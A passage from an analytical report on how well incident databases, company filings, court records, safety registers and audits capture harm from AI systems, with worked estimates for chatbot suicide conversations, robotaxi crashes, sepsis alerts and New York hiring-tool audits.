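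The table also assumes that each refused applicant is a separate case, but in practice thousands can pass the filters together. If a regulator or a lawyer obtains the lender's data, all 10,000 refusals become visible at once, much as the false fraud findings in Michigan eventually did. Harms from embedded systems probably enter the databases rarely, with many victims per entry, whereas deepfakes are entered one at a time. If so, counting entries would understate the harm from embedded systems more than counting victims would, but none of the three databases counts victims consistently.

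### A harm rate worked out from usage data

Incident databases also miss most harm from the best-known chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues' calculations for Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide and self-harm show how much information is needed to estimate a harm rate.

They began with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were American. ChatGPT received 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots, depending on the month, so they scaled its American users up to cover every chatbot. This gave 34 million weekly American users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

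OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That comes to roughly 50,000 conversations a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end, or about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the share that went badly from OpenAI's own tests of its successive models. They put undesired responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table splits their 2025 total across these periods, assuming that the number of users grew steadily through the year.

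| Period | Conversations | Undesired responses | Harmful conversations | Harmful per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million | 200,000 |
| January to July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million | 460,000 |
| August and September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million | 240,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million | 110,000 |

The rows for 2025 add up to 4 million harmful conversations, 1.67 times the 2024 figure, while exposure tripled. The rate in 2025 was therefore about 0.56 times its 2024 level (1.67 ÷ 3). Mengesha and colleagues invert the fraction, printing 3/1.7 = 0.55, but this doesn't affect their conclusion that these conversations became safer on average while the total number of harmful ones rose.

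The monthly figures complicate that conclusion. On the same assumptions, the number of harmful conversations more than doubled in early 2025 and then fell well below its 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing calendar years hides such reversals. The annual totals alone suggest that the problem was still growing at the end of 2025, when it was probably shrinking.

The calculation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's data. It assumes that the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, held throughout both years, that each user had one such conversation a week, and that Americans resemble ChatGPT users elsewhere. The response rates come from tests on "challenging" conversations, so they may overstate how often ordinary ones went wrong. OpenAI gave no results for models older than GPT-4o, and some models do worse as a conversation gets longer.

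The boldest assumption is that rival chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. By May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini. Companion apps such as Character.AI, whose personas tend to agree with users, are popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known suicide cases. If 60% of rival chatbots' responses had remained undesired throughout 2025, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 0.43, with roughly 5 million harmful conversations. Even this smaller fall assumes that OpenAI's test scores are accurate.

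An error in the 0.15% figure that was the same in both years would change the totals but not the rate, and the number of users hardly affects the rate either. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 essentially reflects OpenAI's own test results, averaged over the months in which each model was the default. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. Their simulation gives a 59% chance that the conversations became safer while exposure grew and a 10% chance that they became more dangerous, with the remaining 32% too close to call. The simulation treats errors in the two years as independent, which is probably too pessimistic because the estimates for both years share much of the same data.

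The incident databases contributed very little to this estimate. They added 12 entries in 2025, against an estimated 4 million harmful conversations, or three per million. Chatbots may well be overrepresented compared with credit models, but at that rate the databases hardly cover chatbots either. The estimate was possible because a company had published figures on its own users, after lawsuits and newspaper stories about suicides. Few lenders or benefits offices publish the share of their automated decisions that were wrong, so nobody can make a similar estimate for most embedded systems.

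### Company filings

American securities law creates a record of AI risk that doesn't depend on journalists. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose in their filings any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* compares these filings with the merged incident databases. Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company that had filed both before and after the incident.

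For the comparison, language models sorted each incident, and each mention of AI in the companies' risk disclosures, into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. An incident counts as disclosed if the company named that type of risk in a filing before the incident or in its next regular filing afterward. Of the 1,901 incidents, 950, or about half, were undisclosed by this measure. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents themselves, or 1.7%.

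Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned in its filings about only one of two types of harm linked to its products in November 2024. The type it had warned about occurred when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a visible insult to one person. In the same month, changes to Google's search ranking algorithms, which most readers never think of as AI, cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80% and threatened the income of the country's independent press.

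The same contrast appears across the whole data set. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false information or a crash, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Differences in how often companies mention each risk don't explain this gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29% of the harms to society fell under a risk the company had already disclosed, compared with 1% in the real data. Investors care about harms that lead to lawsuits or lost sales, and no particular person can sue over damage to the news media as a whole.

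Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58% of the incidents in which they provided the system, but for 24% of those in which they only deployed it. This fits the suspicion that AI is less visible when it is embedded in a company's operations. The mix of companies may also explain some of the gap. Tesla had disclosed the risk in advance for 93% of its incidents, while Amazon had done so for 8 of 150. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents in the comparison, so a few companies' disclosure practices can change these percentages substantially.

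For 68% of incidents in 2022, the company never disclosed the type of risk involved. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026, but most of what companies added was general warnings. Where a company had disclosed a risk both before and after an incident, it left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific changes in another 44%. Such filings can show that a company worries about AI errors, but they rarely show how many it made.

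Filings also don't cover most deployed AI. Three quarters of the merged incidents (6,771) involve no SEC-registered company. The filings therefore leave out police forces, welfare offices and OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Because the comparison starts from incidents the press had already found, it can't identify harms that both reporters and companies missed.

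### Courts and insurers

Court records are selected differently from incident reports and contain a different mix of AI problems. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares entries in the AI Incident Database with opinions from US federal courts. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 14.9% of the incidents, while similar topics made up 4.7% of the opinions. Another 26.4% of the incidents concerned safety failures and the limits of AI systems, and these had no clear counterpart in the opinions.

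On this evidence, the press exposes discrimination better than the federal courts do, which is a point in favour of the incident databases. The comparison is inexact, though, because the incident category also includes misrepresentation, such as an insulting portrayal of a group, and because many disputes settle before a judge writes an opinion. Court opinions can add cases to the record, but they give no better idea of how common each harm is.

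*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that use AI barely appear. That gap is awkward for the insurance industry, because most insurance brokers have these companies as clients.

One explanation is that deployers cause little harm. Another is that the losses they cause go unrecognised, and two things suggest this is at least partly right. First, copyright owners sue the providers that trained a model. Second, when a deployer's AI causes a loss, the claim usually falls under a policy written for something else. Trout and colleagues say that most of insurers' exposure to frontier AI agents is "silent coverage", under ordinary cyber, professional or general liability policies in which AI risk is neither priced nor excluded. For example, a hospital's insurer would see a negligence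 claim, and a lender's insurer a complaint about unfair treatment.

Insurers could use files they already hold to find out how much they are missing. Trout and colleagues want them to pool incident data, as American insurers once did with closed medical malpractice claims, and to require a technical investigation before settling a major AI claim. An insurer could start more cheaply by drawing a random sample of settled claims against hospitals, lenders and employers and checking whether AI played a part in each. This sample would include losses that journalists never heard about, although it would still miss people who never made a claim.

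## What compulsory safety registers show

In the United States, companies that make driverless cars or medical devices must report certain failures to a regulator. Both kinds of product include many narrow AI systems, and companies must report whether or not the press covers the failure, so the registers offer a check on records built from news. Mengesha and colleagues place vehicle crash filings in the strongest of their four tiers of evidence. But calculating a harm rate from the crash filings takes a lot of work, and it is hardly possible from the medical reports.

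### What car companies must report

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, issued a standing order requiring crash reports. It covers automated driving systems, which aim to do all the driving, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. The order applies to a crash if the system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

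NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must now report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. For automated driving, companies must also report a crash if a vehicle needs towing. They must file monthly reports on milder automated-driving crashes if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated car crashed alone or hit something. Companies that fail to report face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. The order names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026).

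Before the amendment, companies had to report automated-driving incidents involving any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. A drop in reports after June 2025 would therefore not show that the cars had become safer.

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counts 1,493 separate automated-driving crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Crashes of cars and other light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, with another 434 in the first half of 2025. Torque News reports 825 incidents from four companies for the period since the amendment. Waymo filed 697 of them.

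We can learn little about the software from many of these crashes. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of crashes with the automation engaged. In 97% of 446 rear-end collisions, another vehicle ran into the automated one.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, tried to separate serious crashes from trivial ones. They read the descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

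| What remains | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Usable reports of crashes on public roads with the automation running | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Waymo crashes among these with no human driver | 64 |

There were more than ten times as many reports as serious crashes. The last step of the sorting relied on judgement, but the researchers kept doubtful cases in, which makes the automated cars look less safe.

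### What mileage adds

Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes of this more serious kind in 2023 and 47 in 2024. They drove more than four times as far in 2024, so the rate fell by a third, from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. A newspaper that reported only the number of crashes could truthfully have said that it had almost tripled.

Over the whole period, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The data cover about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have been involved in about one fatal crash over that distance, so Waymo's total of zero could easily be luck.

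According to Waymo's own published analysis, its cars had about 180 injury crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that comparable human drivers would have had. About three crashes involved a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected with human drivers.

Waymo counted its crashes using the reports it files with NHTSA. For human drivers, it used police records of passenger-vehicle crashes on the kinds of road its cars used, leaving out freeways. It weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others. It also raised the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

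The company has an obvious interest in the result, so it matters how much the result depends on these choices. The correction for unreported crashes has only a moderate effect. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag opened was also 82% lower, with no correction.

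The choice of streets could matter more. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and his colleagues used 1.27. The reporting correction explains part of this gap. Much of the rest is probably because the institute's figure covers the whole urban area, while Waymo's is weighted towards the streets its cars use. The institute also counted fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo, since it discarded those that seemed too minor for a police report. The closeness of the two studies' estimated reductions, 81% and 82%, is therefore partly a coincidence, but it is reassuring that such different methods both give a large reduction.

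Some of the reduction comes from empty cars rather than better driving. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, so there were fewer people to hurt. This benefits the public unless empty cars add enough traffic to cancel the benefit.

### Companies that publish no mileage

In 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, had 38 driverless crashes of the more serious kind, compared with Waymo's 16. Cruise may have been more dangerous or may have driven more miles. The institute could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because only Waymo published the necessary mileage, and NHTSA does not require companies to report it. In May 2026, the agency decided to keep its crash-reporting order in its current form.

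The good result for robotaxis covers only one company, and a company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage.

A small crash count can look much worse once it is compared with the distance driven, as estimates for Tesla's robotaxis show. Fortune (2026) set 14 crashes in Austin against an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's own figure for minor collisions, an average driver would have had about four crashes over that distance. On counts alone, Tesla looks better than Waymo, which had reported about 50 incidents in the same city over a similar period, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

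Chance is unlikely to explain a difference between 14 and four. The human benchmark is less reliable, because companies must report small impacts that many drivers would never report. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes for most of a year, which the order lets companies request. It later released all 17. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, most were not the automated system's fault, though some were worrying.

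Crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance are a bigger gap in the record. Carmakers have installed these systems in millions of vehicles, most of them privately owned, but have to report only the crashes they know about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it, and that the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will therefore report more crashes than one whose cars do not, even if its system is no more dangerous.

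*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, reports 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in which an airbag opened between January and September 2026, about 2.7 times the figure for the same months of 2025. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles driven. But city driving, which is harder than motorway driving, made up a growing share of those miles, so the software has not necessarily become worse. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that an investigation had found the three crashes in redacted federal records, so even deaths can be hard for outsiders to find in a compulsory register.

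### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. The list had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, most of them for radiology. It leaves out many hospital prediction tools, which the FDA does not regulate as devices.

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

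*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. About 16% described harm, and 66% described a hazard that could have caused it. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in how people used a device accounted for only 7%, but they were about four times as likely to end in harm. A laboratory test of the algorithm would miss both kinds of problem.

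A later study suggests that even these modest numbers are hard to interpret. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, and that another 148 contained too little information to tell. A device on the FDA's list may be a large scanner with one AI function, and reports about its power supply are filed together with reports about its diagnoses.

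Recalls are a firmer sign of trouble, because a company or the regulator has concluded that something needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of the devices, about 6%, to 182 recalls, around 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. More thorough testing before sale might have revealed some of those problems, although a recall can also concern a fault that never reached a patient.

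The reports almost certainly miss a large share of software errors. Suppose a program that sorts scans by urgency marks a patient's scan as normal, a busy radiologist also reads it as normal, and another hospital finds the tumour a year later. The patient's doctors may well blame the radiologist or the speed of the disease. Nobody checks how the program marked the scan, so the manufacturer never learns of the error and cannot report it. A broken infusion pump is far easier to notice, because it stops or sounds an alarm in front of a nurse.

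A miss may also look like normal performance. Suppose a device reads a million scans a year, 5,000 of which show a disease, and detects 90% of those cases, as its maker promised. It will miss 500 cases, and people may regard none of those misses as malfunctions. If the FDA receives reports of five of them, the recording probability is 1%. These figures are invented, but a hospital group could do the calculation with real ones by comparing a year of the device's outputs with patients' later diagnoses.

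### Registers beside news databases

No published study appears to have matched either register with the public incident databases event by event, but the totals give a rough idea of the difference in coverage.

| Record | Period | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Automated-driving crashes reported to NHTSA | July 2021 to June 2025 | 1,493 |
| Those serious enough for a police report, by the institute's judgement | July 2021 to December 2024 | 159 |
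| Tesla driver-assistance crashes with an open airbag | January to September 2026 | 950 |
| MAUDE reports in the study by Lyell and colleagues | 2015 to October 2021 | 266 |
| AI Incident Database, all subjects | To mid-2026 | 1,460 |
| Three news-based databases combined, all subjects | 2016 to September 2026 | 9,001 |

The AI Incident Database's gap in coverage of robotaxis may be smaller than it looks. The register holds more automated-driving crashes than the database holds incidents of all kinds, but most of those crashes were too minor to belong in the database. The database could in principle contain all 159 of the more serious ones.

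Driver assistance is a better test, because an opened airbag usually means a violent crash. Motorhead's growth figures imply about 350 such Tesla crashes from January to September 2025. The AI Incident Database has only about 180 entries for all of 2025, excluding deepfakes. Unless single entries covered many crashes, it recorded at most about half of the Tesla crashes, and probably far fewer, since its entries also cover other kinds of AI incident. The comparison is seriously limited, though, because NHTSA requires a report whenever the system was running shortly before the crash, even if the driver caused it, while an incident database is meant to record events in which AI played a part.

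A researcher could measure the databases' coverage by searching them for each of the 159 serious robotaxi crashes. NHTSA publishes only the month of a crash, so some matches would be uncertain, but the company, city and description would settle many of them. The result would be the share of these crashes that the databases record, which has been measured for few other kinds of AI harm.

News coverage seems to have made robotaxis look more dangerous than they are, at least in Waymo's case. Two crashes dominated their reputation. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes, although they may not be representative. In the mileage data, Waymo's crash rate is much lower than that of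 human drivers. The register has recorded far more driver-assistance crashes than the databases can have, but without independent mileage figures nobody can say whether these systems are more or less dangerous than their news coverage suggests. The same is true of medical devices.

The register also misses incidents that reporters can find. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the corrected software was in place. Waymo reported no collisions, so a crash register would not have included these incidents.

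### Why monitored sectors are unusual

Waymo's safety record does not show that AI in welfare or lending is equally safe. Crashes are easy to count because they leave damage, witnesses and often video. A robotaxi company also owns its cars and records what their sensors detect, whereas a benefits office that wrongly stops a payment may have no sign that anything went wrong. The same reporting law would probably yield far fewer reports from benefits offices, however much harm they did.

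Monitoring can also reduce the harm it measures. Avride is a robotaxi developer little known outside the industry. NHTSA identified 16 crashes of Avride's vehicles in Texas and opened an investigation in May 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Only one crash had caused an injury, which was minor. By August, Avride had recalled the software in 223 vehicles because it could change lanes without yielding. A hiring program with a comparable fault could go on rejecting people for years, because no agency receives a report of each rejection. Harm rates in monitored sectors are therefore likely to be lower than those of similar systems that nobody monitors.

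These registers may instead overstate the risk from AI as a whole. Governments created them for cars and medical devices because both can kill people. Much unmonitored AI sorts email or recommends songs, and may well do less harm than a driverless car.

Road safety also has a record of human performance, which other sectors often lack. Police forces and highway agencies had recorded crashes and miles driven for decades before the first robotaxi, so researchers could compare robotaxis' crash rates with those of human drivers. When a welfare office automates fraud checks, even a complete list of the program's errors will not show whether automation made matters worse unless the office also knows how often its caseworkers used to accuse innocent people.

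## What audits find when embedded systems are examined

Most hospital risk scores and hiring programs have no compulsory register of their errors. To find out how often they go wrong, someone has to audit them, which means using data about a system to examine its performance or effects. Some audits of embedded systems have produced alarming results, but whether these are typical of embedded AI depends on how the auditors came to examine those particular systems.

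### Epic's sepsis alerts

Epic released the first version of its sepsis predictor in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert. Researchers at the University of Michigan could test it because their hospital used it and had both the scores and the patients' records. They studied 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, which included 2,552 cases of sepsis. The model produced alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.

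Researchers usually summarize such a model's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

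Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The company used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, a model can do well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team excluded scores generated after a clinician had stepped in, because an alert by then is of little use.

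Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the original model, from slightly worse than chance to the best figure that Epic had reported. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, several illnesses or cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan's 0.63 was a sound measurement of the model at one hospital but a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

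Those results are now partly out of date, because Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Range across the four health systems | Original model | Version 2 |
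|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, and Epic's figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, were broadly accurate this time. It still raises so many false alarms that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

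In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the old model despite its bad results. By then, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had moved to the new one.

The four health systems in the 2026 study contributed data from nine hospitals, about 1% of those 731. These hospitals may not be typical, and it is hard to say whether others would get better or worse results. The new model did worse at the two specialised academic centres than at the systems that included community or safety-net hospitals, so an ordinary hospital might get better results than Michigan did. But all four systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients, and a small hospital may lack the staff to do that or to notice when the model goes wrong.

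### A score that measured spending instead of illness

Other audits look for differences between groups of people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Its data came from a large teaching hospital that used the score. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those who got the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

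The bias arose because the program used the predicted cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The program could therefore predict costs accurately and still rank sick Black patients too low. The program's maker confirmed the bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers to reduce it.

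### Hospitals' own tests

Published audits cover only a few products, but hospitals also test models privately. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

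The survey asks hospitals what proportion of their models they have tested for bias on their own patients' data. The 44% counts those that tested most or all of their models and excludes hospitals that tested fewer, as *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal analysis by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports this measure separately from the share of hospitals that did any testing, and adds a later year. Its accuracy figure for 2023 differs slightly from Nong's.

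| Hospitals that use predictive AI and have tested it | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all models, for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least some models, for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Most or all models, for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least some models, for bias | 73% | 74% |

In 2024, 58% of these hospitals also monitored most or all of their models after putting them into use. Hospitals therefore seem to examine their predictive models much more than the lack of published audits might suggest.

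These are hospitals' own answers, however, usually from the chief information officer, and only about half of hospitals responded. In 2024, 15% of users did not know whether their hospital had tested any model for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias. That leaves about 3% who said they had tested none for accuracy and about 5% who said they had tested none for bias. The survey doesn't record how thorough the tests were or their results. A study like Michigan's and a quick comparison on one ward would both count as testing for accuracy.

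Testing was less common at small, rural and independent hospitals, though these are the hospitals most likely to need a local test. Nong points out that they tend to buy models off the shelf, and that developers may have designed those models for very different patients.

The mix of AI in hospitals has also changed since these surveys. By 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier, and 69% used predictive AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. A hospital that tests all its risk scores may therefore not have examined any of its most widely used AI, which runs inside medical record systems and often relies on a general-purpose model.

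### Hiring software in New York

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use an automated hiring or promotion tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

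Few employers published anything in the law's first months. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audits (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). The researchers had drawn the 391 at random from a list of 511 employers. Most were firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, but the researchers had also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot search. The pilot had found 14 such employers. If all were on the list, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them, so the rate among other employers was probably well below 5%.

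A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human judgement. Two firms with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each firm decides for itself whether it is covered. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that should and don't. Eighteen of the sampled employers had a public audit. Among those that used a covered tool, the share with a public audit could have been from 5%, if every sampled employer used one, to 100%, if only those 18 did.

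Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told another research team that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Employers have a reason to withhold such results, since publishing them could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines.

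For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every public audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 they found, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding of nine low ratios in 386, because the 53% is a share of audits, not of ratios. The 386 ratios came from only 13 reports, about 30 in each, so the nine low ones could have been spread over as many as nine reports. When an audit calculates many ratios, some for small groups, one of them can also fall below 0.8 by chance.

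Missing data makes even the published ratios uncertain. Suppose that in the example above, the employer doesn't know the sex of another 50 applicants. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced only 40 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If it advanced all 50 women, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest possible value of each ratio in this way, wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants. That value was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios, and for 28% even if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

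Some audits reveal almost nothing about the tool. At least one used randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants. The law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and the data, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own formal procedure for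 such checks or consulted the city's technology office.

One company can have several violations, so the auditors did not necessarily find fault with 17 of the 32. Still, a failure rate can depend heavily on the examiner. Of the two reviews of the same companies and documents, one found at least 17 times as many problems as the other.

The 32 companies were also an unusually compliant group. Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The sample therefore excluded any company that used a covered tool but published no audit.

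The city might have learned of such companies from complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the right department. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply. The department replied that it saw no sign of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to look for violators that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that performs these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, though their account of the city's response agrees with DLA Piper's.

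### Fraud checks on benefit claims

The two best-known cases in public benefits are both over. In one, after years of complaints and lawsuits, Michigan reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that its MIDAS program had made without human involvement, and reversed about 93% of them. That error rate among accusations is damning, but it doesn't show what share of all claimants the program accused or how much real fraud it missed.

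The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud in their claims for childcare benefit and forced many to repay large sums. It used a risk model to select claims for checking. The country's data protection authority, which could demand internal records, found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality as an indicator in that model. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It is hard to determine how much of the harm came from the model, because harsh repayment rules and officials' suspicion of parents also played a large part.

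In 2021, Amsterdam began developing Smart Check, a model to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate, and followed the recommended practices for fair AI. When tests showed bias, the city revised the model. It then tried Smart Check on real applications and found that some bias remained, including against women, so it scrapped the system. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, gives September 2023 as the end date.

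The details became public because Amsterdam responded to a records request by releasing several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* analysed them and published their findings in 2025. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, earlier journalism had covered the worst uses of such technology, many of them poorly designed. The reporters chose Amsterdam because the city had tried hard to be fair.

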